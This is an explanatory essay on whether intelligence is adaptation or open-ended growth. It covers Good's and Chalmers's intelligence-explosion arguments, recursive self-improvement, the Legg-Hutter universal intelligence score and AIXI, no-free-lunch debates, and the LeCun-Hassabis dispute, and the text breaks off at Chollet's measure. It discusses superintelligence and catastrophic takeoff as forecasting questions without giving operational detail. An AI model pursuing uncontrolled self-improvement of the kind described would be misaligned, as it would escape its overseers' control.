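# Intelligence as adaptation or as open-ended growth, and what each view implies for superintelligence forecasts

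## Two ideas of intelligence and the forecasts that depend on them

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, whereas a chess program exceeds it at only one. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build such a system, how soon it would follow the first machines of roughly human ability, and how dangerous the change would be. Some of this disagreement is about computer chips and research budgets, but much of it comes from an older dispute about what intelligence is.

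On one view, intelligence is a general capacity that minds have to different degrees, and machines can rise far above the human level, perhaps by improving themselves. On the other view, intelligence is a kind of adaptation, meaning either a fit between a mind and its environment or efficiency in learning to cope with that environment. An environment here is whatever a mind acts on and gets observations and rewards from, such as a game, a laboratory or a society. Adaptation theorists often conclude that intelligence has limits, or that much of it depends on things outside the mind.

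The more dramatic forecasts depend on recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do research that yields better AI systems, which then do the research better. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term broadly, to include loops in which humans still do almost all of the work, fully automated loops, and loops whose gains soon die out. This breadth is useful because AI already helps with AI research, so the loop exists in a weak form and the open question is what it will produce. One possible result is an intelligence explosion, a period in which recursive self-improvement makes AI capability grow at an increasing rate.

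Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. According to *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days and moderate if it takes months or years, and he thinks any takeoff is highly likely to be fast or moderate.

### Good's argument and its hidden premises

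The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could set a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, turned the remark into an argument. In numbered steps it runs:

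1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass any human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could.
4. Humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so that machine could design one better than itself.
5. The same holds for each machine in turn, so there will be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence will fall far behind.

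Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he left step 4 and the repetition in step 5 unstated. The philosopher David Chalmers added them in *The Singularity* (2010), and once they are stated, "unquestionably" looks too strong. Step 5 holds only if a better machine is also a better designer of machines and the improvements do not dwindle from one generation to the next, and Good did not argue for either condition.

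Chalmers restated the argument as explicit premises so that critics could see exactly which claims they could deny. He called a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his version of superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. He qualified each premise with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

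The step from AI to AI+ assumes that people can extend whatever method gave them human-level AI. Some methods would not extend. Biological reproduction reliably makes human-level minds, but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Emulating a human brain more faithfully would not make the emulation more intelligent than the brain either. Machine learning can be extended because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, and Chalmers expected any AI produced this way to lead to AI+ fairly soon. A critic could object that humans are already at or near the upper limit of possible intelligence, but Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach that limit, and it is hard to find a reason why it should have.

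The move from AI+ to AI++ is shakier. It rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. Chalmers also considered a case in which a 10 percent gain leads only to a 5 percent gain, then to 2.5 percent, and so on. The gains never stop, but together they total about 21 percent. Because both series start with the same step, an observer could not tell from a successful first round of self-improvement which one was under way.

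Chalmers defended proportionality by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their intelligence is small on any scale that includes mice, but Turing designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. This comparison is suggestive at best, because both people faced the same stock of unsolved problems, whereas each generation of machines would face the problems that its predecessors had failed to solve.

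Chalmers's argument also depends on the assumption that nothing stops the process early. The possible obstacles he listed were wars, accidents, shortages of energy or money, and the unwillingness of humans to build AI+ or of machines to build their successors. He thought unwillingness was the most likely obstacle, which makes his conclusion much more conditional than Good's.

The argument also does not establish how fast takeoff would be. Chalmers derived its speed from a further premise, that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than a brain. By "soon" he meant within decades, though he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable. Someone could accept all of his premises and still expect a takeoff far slower than Bostrom's. When takeoff begins is a separate question. Good wrongly expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but that mistake does not affect his argument.

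### Intelligence as adaptation

In *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, describes an ant making its way home across a beach shaped by wind and waves. It angles up a slope, goes round a pebble, stops, and sets off again. Drawn on paper, its path is irregular and hard to describe, but the ant is following a few simple rules. Simon writes that the path's complexity is "a complexity in the surface of the beach, not a complexity in the ant". Another small creature with its home in the same spot might well take a similar path.

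Simon then extended his claim about the ant to people. He argued that a human being, viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple, and that the apparent complexity of human behaviour largely reflects the complexity of the surroundings. To make this believable, he counted a person's memory, with its store of learned information, as part of the environment rather than the organism. On this view, only a few built-in features of the mind limit how well thinking can adapt to a problem. The rest is learned, and people can improve it by inventing and remembering better methods.

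If Simon was right, a forecaster who attributes human achievements to the power of the individual brain gives it far too much credit, and may overestimate how much a machine would gain from a better "brain". But Simon's ant example also lends some support to the opposing view. He mentions that the ant cannot see far, deals with each obstacle as it comes, and is easy to trap in a long detour. Although the beach explains the shape of the ant's path, a creature with more foresight would get home sooner across the same sand.

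Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources" in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Under this definition, an intelligent system has roughly constant processing power, must respond in real time, and must accept tasks that nobody prepared it for. For most of these tasks, it has no perfect procedure or no time to carry one out. It adapts by using past experience to guess at the future and by dividing its limited resources among demands that always exceed them. Its guesses may turn out badly, but it must adjust in light of its own experience and within its own lifetime, which distinguishes intelligence from the adaptation of a species by evolution.

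On this definition, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, called instinct in animals and computation in computers. A sorting program is fast and flawless but not intelligent. Intelligence is an advantage only when the surroundings change somewhat predictably, so that the past is a fair but imperfect guide to the future. If they hardly change, instinct is simpler and more efficient, and if they change completely unpredictably, neither instinct nor intelligence works.

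The adaptation view is compatible with machines surpassing humans, and most adaptation theorists accept that they can. The most emphatic recent statement of this position is *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), whose four authors include the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun. They argue that evolution specialised humans for survival in the physical world, and that people think themselves general only because they cannot see what they are unable to do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history. They write that he is good at chess by human standards but not by any objective standard, since it takes little effort today to write a program that plays far better. They want AI researchers to aim for a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do,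 and can also do useful things that humans cannot. They therefore treat human performance as a low standard in most areas and as irrelevant in some, rather than as a limit on machines.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about superintelligence often go wrong because participants treat several questions as one. These include whether intelligence is a single quantity, whether it has a ceiling near the human level, and whether self-improvement accelerates.

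The dispute over intelligence as a single quantity became public in December 2025, when LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called him "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Goldfeder and colleagues describe Hassabis as arguing that a brain is general in the way a Turing machine is, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. They reply that actual brains have little time, memory or attention, so they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. Both claims may well be true, but neither settles a forecast, because a superintelligence would have to outdo humans at nearly all the cognitive tasks that humans take on, not solve every possible problem.

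A single scale of intelligence would still be convenient, but researchers do not widely agree on any of the six candidate definitions that Chen (2026) compared in *On the universal definition of intelligence*. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed scoring an agent by its expected reward over all computable environments, while François Chollet proposed scoring it by how efficiently it acquires new skills. The choice of scale matters because, as Chalmers pointed out, an argument for an intelligence explosion that succeeds on one scale will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one.

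Chalmers also showed that the argument can work without appealing to intelligence. It can start from a narrower ability, such as programming, if each gain in that ability brings a proportional gain in the ability to create better programmers. If large enough gains in programming also bring at least some gain in another ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, then both abilities explode, absent defeaters. A critic who denies that intelligence is one thing has therefore not yet answered Good. But Good's defenders must still show that the two abilities are linked, because abilities that go together in humans need not go together in machines.

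Whether intelligence has a limit depends on how it is defined. If it is the set of problems a system can solve, Wang sees no limit and thinks it may be inevitable that machines will become more intelligent than people. If it is a set of principles for coping with scarce knowledge and resources, a machine that follows them is doing what humans do, possibly with more power, and Wang finds no room for a "superintelligence" that works on principles beyond human comprehension. This limit is much weaker than it sounds, because a machine that humans could in principle understand could still beat every human at every task.

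Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may come near the human level of it, but he disputes the assumed rate of growth. Even if machine intelligence doubled every two years, he calculates, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which would be remarkable progress but not an explosion in Bostrom's sense. He also notes that world population grew so fast in the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model projected it would reach infinity by 2026. It is now on course to level off at around 11 billion. The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that a growth trend will continue, but it cannot show when AI's growth would slow or how capable AI would be by then.

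In *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* (2018), Wang, Liu and Dougherty distinguish a system's problem-solving score at a given time from the rate at which that score rises, and they use "intelligence" only for the rate. An ordinary program has a fixed score, so its rate is zero. They think most machine-learning algorithms improve towards a plateau. They hope to build a system whose score would rise at a steady rate forever, whereas believers in an intelligence explosion imagine one whose score and rate would both grow exponentially.

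So they are willing to treat intelligence as a single measurable quantity, as Good's followers do. They think its upper bound is not much above the human level, and they see no convincing evidence that any system could accelerate its own improvement exponentially. They still expect machines to overtake humans in total problem-solving ability, because a score that rises steadily and without limit must eventually pass any fixed level.

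Wang, Liu and Dougherty define intelligence as a rate of learning, and the weak point in their argument is the claim that it has a ceiling. They defend this claim by arguing that nobody has evidence of a thinking mechanism fundamentally better than the human one. But a rate of learning depends on hardware as well as mechanism. The same mechanism on a computer ten times as fast could learn up to ten times as much in a year if data and experience kept pace, and by their own measure it would then be far more intelligent than a human.

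## Scoring a mind across all possible environments

Anyone who forecasts that machines will keep becoming more intelligent needs a way to measure their intelligence. IQ is little help because it only ranks people against each other. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes an absolute score that could apply to a person, a dog, a chess program or a machine unlike anything alive. The paper collects definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, takes their common core to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expresses that ability as a formula.

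### How the score works

At each step, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent's only aim is to collect as much reward as it can. People also train animals with rewards, because they can't explain the task in words. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a reward only for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins were biased, an intelligent player would eventually notice and change its guess.

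The score of an agent is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where:

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
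- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer. Legg and Hutter call this computer the reference machine.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

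The environments are restricted to computable ones because some of the others have no finite description, so nobody could run a test in them. Little is lost, since no known law of physics breaks this restriction. The cap on total reward keeps the sum of an endless stream of rewards finite. The usual way to do this is to discount future rewards at a fixed rate, but that also fixes how far ahead an agent should plan. Looking five moves ahead, for example, is enough for noughts and crosses but far too little for chess.

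The weights are the most debatable part. Nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments, so Legg and Hutter followed Occam's razor and gave more weight to simpler ones. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but 58 would be wrong on an IQ test because the rule behind it is needlessly complicated. Legg and Hutter wanted their score to reward agents that also prefer simpler rules. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

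The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores close to the bottom. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because it collects reward in one fairly complex environment and almost nowhere else. A simple program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher than Deep Blue, because almost every environment has regularities it can exploit. A program that also plans ahead does better still. Legg and Hutter illustrate the benefit of planning with a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a little on every turn. Climbing earns nothing, so an agent that maximizes only its next reward never chooses to climb, even though the ride down earns sixteen times what a rest would have earned on that turn.

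Legg and Hutter did not know how a human would score. Much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and they thought some machine-learning algorithms might do better. Nobody can answer the question by calculation, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the score as only asymptotically computable, so any practical test has to approximate it.

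The score also ignores how much computing power an agent uses. Legg and Hutter disagree on this with Wang, who makes scarce resources part of the definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. They consider efficiency important but separate from intelligence. However, their score does favor one kind of efficiency, because an agent that learns from less experience starts collecting reward sooner.

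### AIXI and the top of the scale

The highest score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter defined in 2000. It works as follows:

1. At the start, AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives simpler ones a higher probability, using the same weights as the score.
2. After each observation and reward, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so that hypotheses which predicted badly count for less.
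3. It works out how much future reward each possible course of action would bring, averaged over all the hypotheses.
4. It takes the first action of the best course, sees what happens and returns to step 2.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent use of this framework, and comes from Google DeepMind, where its co-authors Legg and Hutter now work. It explains that AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because it will try something unfamiliar whenever it expects the information to be useful later. An agent built for one particular environment can beat AIXI there, but no agent beats it on the weighted average over all environments, which is what the score measures.

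No agent can score above 1 on this average, because the weights add up to at most 1 and no environment gives a total reward above 1. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) use a slightly different version of the score, which discounts future rewards, and show that every agent falls strictly between 0 and 1. The score is always above 0 because one environment gives the full reward whatever the agent does, and always below 1 because another never gives any reward.

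AIXI is not computable, so no program can match its score exactly if the agent's future has no fixed end. But programs can come as close as anyone likes. Leike and Hutter describe one that looks up AIXI's actions in a table for a fixed number of steps, then repeats an arbitrary action forever. If the table is long enough, discounting makes the rewards after it almost worthless. The table would be absurdly large and nobody knows how to fill it in, so the result doesn't offer a practical way to build such an agent. More practical approximations of AIXI improve with more computing power, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it to make steady gains.

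The ceiling has limited use in forecasting. A score that cannot pass 1 cannot grow exponentially for long, so anyone who predicts exponential growth in intelligence must mean some other quantity. But a maximum does not show how far below it people are, and the weights make differences in score hard to interpret. If the shortest description of some scientific problem is 1,000 bits long, solving it perfectly would add at most $2^{-1000}$ to an agent's score, a decimal that begins with about 300 zeros. A machine could therefore become better than all of humanity at physics and medicine with almost no increase in its score.

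### Why the ranking depends on the reference machine

To see how much the weights matter, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A is very good in the simplest environment and poor in the others, while agent B is fair in the two simpler ones and excellent in the most complex.

| Environment | Original weight | Reversed weight | Reward of A | Reward of B |
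|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Third | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

With the original weights, A scores 0.45 + 0.075 + 0.025 = 0.55 and B scores 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.1125 = 0.4875, so A is the more intelligent agent. With the weights reversed, A scores 0.2875 and B scores 0.6375, so B is the more intelligent agent even though neither has changed.

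Changing the reference machine can reverse the weights like this because complexity is the length of a program, which depends on the language. If a machine came with the third environment built in, a one-bit program could describe that environment. A well-known theorem shows that switching machines changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. A few hundred bits are negligible when measuring the complexity of a very long file, but they matter when ranking agents, because every bit doubles or halves an environment's weight. In the example above, the winner changes even though no environment's complexity changes by more than two bits.

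Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if both machines were simple. In 2015, Leike and Hutter proved that the effect could be severe.

In their main construction, Leike and Hutter start with any policy that a computer could follow, however foolish. They then choose a reference machine that gives great weight to one environment, which behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent does anything else, its reward drops to zero and stays there. If AIXI takes its starting beliefs from this machine, it will stick to the policy unless it expects to earn almost nothing that way. It never learns that the penalty isn't real, because it could only find out by departing from the policy. Leike and Hutter call these starting beliefs a dogmatic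 prior. In a task where the agent must predict a string of bits, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

An AIXI that uses one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any policy a program can carry out, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can. If the agent's life has a fixed length, all policies tie for the highest score on some machine. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

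Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. An obvious candidate is a machine that can imitate an ordinary computer with a short program, but the rigged machines can do that too. For example, if the dogmatic AIXI abandons its policy only when it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward, its machine can imitate the ordinary one with ten extra bits. The definition also depends on which machine counts as ordinary, so it leaves the original choice unresolved.

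The proofs show that for almost any ranking, some machine will produce it, but they leave open whether two everyday programming languages would rank, say, a person and a modern AI model differently. Genewein and colleagues now concede that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They say they use the score as a way of thinking about what happens as the range of tasks widens, rather than literally.

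The dogmatic prior also bears on the dispute about adaptation. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers had conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment, but with a bad enough prior it does not. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that explores more, and its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever machine it starts with. To do this, however, it has to try actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Even an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power therefore depends on how well its starting assumptions fit its environment, much as adaptation theorists would expect.

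### No free lunch

The mathematicians David Wolpert and William Macready published their "no free lunch" theorems in 1997. The theorems cover algorithms that search a finite set of points for a good one and never look at the same point twice. If every possible problem has the same weight, all such algorithms do equally well on average, so any advantage one has over another on some problems is exactly offset by a disadvantage on others.

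The smallest interesting case, three points that each have a value of 0 or 1, is easy to check by hand. The eight possible functions are 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. An algorithm has to find a 1 by looking at one point at a time. Whichever point it tries first, four of the eight functions have a 1 there. Of the other four, two have a 1 at the second point it tries, one has a 1 only at the third, and 000 has no 1. The counts are the same for an algorithm that works from left to right, one that picks points at random and one that uses each value to choose its next point.

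Prediction works the same way. Suppose one rule looks at the first two values and guesses that the third will repeat the second. It is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111. The opposite rule is right for the other four, so neither is better. Now suppose constant functions are more common, so that 000 and 111 have a probability of 1/4 each and the remaining six have 1/12 each. The first rule is then right two-thirds of the time and the opposite rule one-third. The theorem no longer applies because the functions are not equally likely.

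In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, who created the Keras machine learning library, used the theorem to argue against an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the theorem proves there is no such thing as general intelligence, because no problem-solving algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems. He concluded that intelligence only makes sense in relation to a specific problem, and that humans are specialised in being human just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses.

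The same year, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel made a broader argument in a personal blog essay, which he later updated and republished on The Intrinsic Perspective. He contrasted a "deistic" view, on which intelligence can be increased without limit, with an evolutionary view, on which every intelligence is an adaptation to some small part of the space of problems. Hoel proposed that any change that makes a mind better at some things makes it worse at others. He preferred this looser principle to the theorem itself because the theorem counts all problems equally, including those that never arise.

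Hoel's main support for the principle is an analogy with evolution. One can define an organism that is fitter in every environment than any existing species is in its own, but nobody could build it. It would have to withstand more heat than bacteria from deep-sea vents, reproduce faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel thinks superintelligence is impossible for the same reason, and that even a fairly good generalist would lose out to specialists. He also cites an experiment by the AI researcher Julian Togelius and colleagues, in which none of the simple game-playing programs tested did well across a whole selection of computer games.

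Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a leading advocate of the view that superintelligence would be catastrophic, answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepts the theorem but denies that it has any bearing on the real world. Someone who thought that every sequence of coin tosses was equally likely would still give even odds on the next toss after seeing a thousand heads in a row. Nobody reasons like that, because the real world is highly structured and its past is a guide to its future.

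Yudkowsky then uses the coin to show how one way of learning can be more general than another. The narrowest rule always predicts heads with a probability of 73 percent, which is perfect if the coin happens to have exactly that bias. A more general rule, due to Laplace, starts with no opinion about the bias. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it puts the probability of heads on the next toss at

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

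After four heads and no tails, for example, Laplace's rule still allows a one-in-six chance of tails. It needs a couple of hundred tosses to predict the 73 percent coin as well as the narrow rule does, but it also works on a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time. A person is more general still, and can see that heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails is a repeating pattern, where Laplace's rule would only ever find one head in three. The most general is Solomonoff induction, the prediction method inside AIXI, which could learn any pattern that a short program can produce. Each more general method does only slightly worse than the one before it on the coins that the earlier method already handled.

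Yudkowsky has the better argument about the theorem. Legg and Hutter had already made the same point, since their score gives simple environments more weight, which violates a condition of the theorem. Chollet's octopus example does not help his case much either. As Yudkowsky points out, people can work on the Moon and octopuses cannot, though evolution prepared neither for it. But the top rung of the ladder of coin rules is not computable, and nobody can infer from the ladder how much computing power a machine would need to be as far above a person as a person is above Laplace's rule.

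This reply doesn't refute Hoel's looser principle, because he based it on trade-offs in the real world, but the principle has other problems. Hoel asks for a single system that is perfect at everything, whereas a superintelligence only has to do much better than people. As a reader commenting on the essay pointed out, the theorems do not stop humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. There may be a frontier at which every gain requires a loss elsewhere, but minds well inside it can improve at many things at once, and Hoel gives no reason to think that people are on it.

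Advances in AI have also weakened the principle. In an update to his essay, Hoel acknowledged that individual AI systems could now do well at many tasks. He had come to expect AI of roughly human generality within his lifetime, though he still ruled out true superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues report that by 2026 frontier AI had produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, translated a 500,000-line program between programming languages in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. If every gain in one skill required an equal loss elsewhere, skills this different should have interfered with each other.

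### LeCun, Hassabis and superhuman adaptable intelligence

The same disagreement lay behind the dispute between Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis in December 2025. In podcast remarks that The Decoder reported, LeCun argued that human intelligence is not general. He said people play chess badly because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play at once. He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers mastered calculus decades ago while robots still cannot do what any cat can.

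Hassabis answered that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he called the brain general because it could in principle learn anything computable. He found it remarkable that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

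Hassabis's definition is too broad to be very useful. Any home computer could also run any program if it had unlimited time and memory, so generality in this sense does not distinguish a brilliant mind from a dull one, or from a computer that nobody has programmed. His remark about inventing chess is more persuasive because it is about what real brains have achieved with limited memory and time. LeCun's chess example shows that people are far from the best possible at something they care about. That is evidence against human generality, but also evidence that machines have plenty of room to surpass people.

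In February 2026 LeCun, Goldfeder and two colleagues developed LeCun's side of the argument into the paper on specialisation introduced in the previous section. Their goal is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outdo people at any important task. They argue for measuring it by how quickly it picks up new skills rather than by a growing list of benchmarks, because the number of possible skills has no limit and nobody could test them all.

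"AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" holds that a definition of a goal for AI should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and it judges Legg and Hutter's definition "not feasible". Its reason is a version of the no-free-lunch argument that assumes limited energy. A system that spreads a finite amount of energy evenly over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those. The paper's slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. As evidence, it cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which made large gains by targeting that single problem. It also cites negative transfer, in which training a network on one task makes it worse at another.

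The budget argument is better than the theorem alone because it applies to the real world, where energy and memory are finite. But it assumes that a general system must treat its tasks as separate and equally important. Tasks often share structure, and Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several at once can then help with all of them. Legg and Hutter's weights also favour simple environments so strongly that an agent could earn most of the available score from a finite number of them. Their scale can be useful even if no agent reaches the maximum score.

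Specialisation inside a system does not rule out superintelligence. Some large AI models already send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters, which Goldfeder and colleagues take as a sign that generality does not work. But if a machine outdoes people at nearly everything, it makes no difference to a forecaster whether it is one undivided network or many specialised parts combined in one system.

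Goldfeder and colleagues' own measure, learning speed, also has the problem that Leike and Hutter found in the universal score. One system may learn languages faster while another learns surgery faster, so ranking them requires deciding how much each task counts. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the comparison to useful tasks, but they leave "useful" undefined and say that the choice hardly affects their argument. It does affect the measure, because changing the weights can change which system ranks first.

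### Can one scale rank all minds?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, think this problem has no solution. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but argue that there are too many kinds of goal and environment, and no non-arbitrary way to sort and weigh them. One model could give a machine an intelligence of 3.56, and an equally plausible model could give it a very different number. They do not cite Leike and Hutter's theorems, but the theorems are close to a mathematical version of their argument.

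Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue against the idea that AI advances along a single scale, from narrow programs to human-level intelligence and then to superintelligence. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who argued that AI may become superhuman in some respects while remaining well below people in others, without ever passing through a humanlike stage. They call this strange intelligence. They also observe that exponential growth has to be growth in a single quantity. If minds have no single order, intelligence cannot be that quantity.

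Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that nobody can see the difference, yet an image-recognition program that had labelled it correctly will now get it badly wrong. Experiments in 2019 by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that such programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people cannot see. This finding counts against critics who took the errors as proof that the program had never understood anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody regards as proof that people lack general intelligence. A bizarre mistake is therefore weak evidence that an AI system is unintelligent. A high IQ score is equally weak evidence that the system has the other abilities that usually go with a high score in people.

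They therefore expect AI with an uneven profile to be much more likely than a superintelligence that beats people at virtually everything, and they think people will probably keep some advantages as long as human brains work differently from machines. This forecast goes further than their argument about weights. The lack of a neutral way to average the tasks doesn't settle whether machines will eventually overtake people at nearly every task, which is an engineering question. Genewein and colleagues also expect uneven progress, but they still think AI could reach superintelligence.

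Other writers had already answered the general charge that superintelligence requires a single scale. In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compares intelligence to strength. Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, meaning he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing and almost any other test. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, because each might win at different things. "Strength" is still a useful word, because people who are strong in one way are usually strong in others.

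Alexander argues that intelligence, like strength, is a bundle of related abilities. The correlation between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, is 0.72, almost as high as the 0.76 correlation between the grip strength of a person's two hands. The pattern also appears among machines, since GPT-4 beats GPT-2 at both halves of the test. He says such a bundle is enough to make an intelligence explosion a coherent idea. If someone locked steroids in a box that only a strong person could open, strength would lead to more strength, and nobody would need a precise definition of strength to see why. He adds that this does not show that an explosion will happen.

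Chilson and Schwitzgebel would reply that the correlations between mental abilities come from one species, humans. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that human abilities are largely separate. Alexander has better evidence that they are correlated, and Legg and Hutter likewise report that standard intelligence tests all measure approximately the same thing. But the correlations in people have causes such as health, schooling and genes, which affect many abilities at once. The corresponding causes in a machine are its size, training data and design. As Alexander says, larger models trained on more data have tended to improve at many things together. They could still improve much more slowly at some things than at others, particularly where data are scarce.

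In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that intelligence is not a single quantity and that AI may run into bottlenecks and plateaus, but they deny that these must come near the human level. Animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet there is a clear gap between people and chimpanzees, and a similar gap could open between machines and people. The comparison shows that an advantage can be decisive even when it is uneven across abilities, but it does not show that AI will acquire one.

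The idea of superintelligence does not need a single scale of intelligence. In the three-environment example, an agent C that earned 0.95, 0.6 and 0.95 would beat A and B in every environment, so it would rank first under any weights. A machine that far exceeded people at nearly all cognitive tasks would be in almost the same position, because only someone who gave enormous weight to the few exceptions could rank people above it.

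Claims about the speed of growth do need one. Suppose an AI system begins with A's abilities and a year later has B's. Its score falls from 0.55 to 0.4875 with the original weights, but more than doubles with the reversed weights. A forecaster who says intelligence will double every year has to specify which abilities count and by how much, because the score could fall over the same year under another reasonable choice.

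## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet measures intelligence only relative to a stated set of tasks, assigns each task a value, and admits that these values are subjective. Legg and Hutter score an agent by how much it achieves, whereas Chollet measures skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a learner gains for the prior knowledge and experience it uses.

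### Chollet's formula

Chollet attributes intelligence to a learner and skill to what the learner produces. The learner practises a task and produces a "skill program", a fixed method for doing the task, which then has to handle new situations on its own. For example, an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games is a learner, and the network it produces for one game is a skill program.

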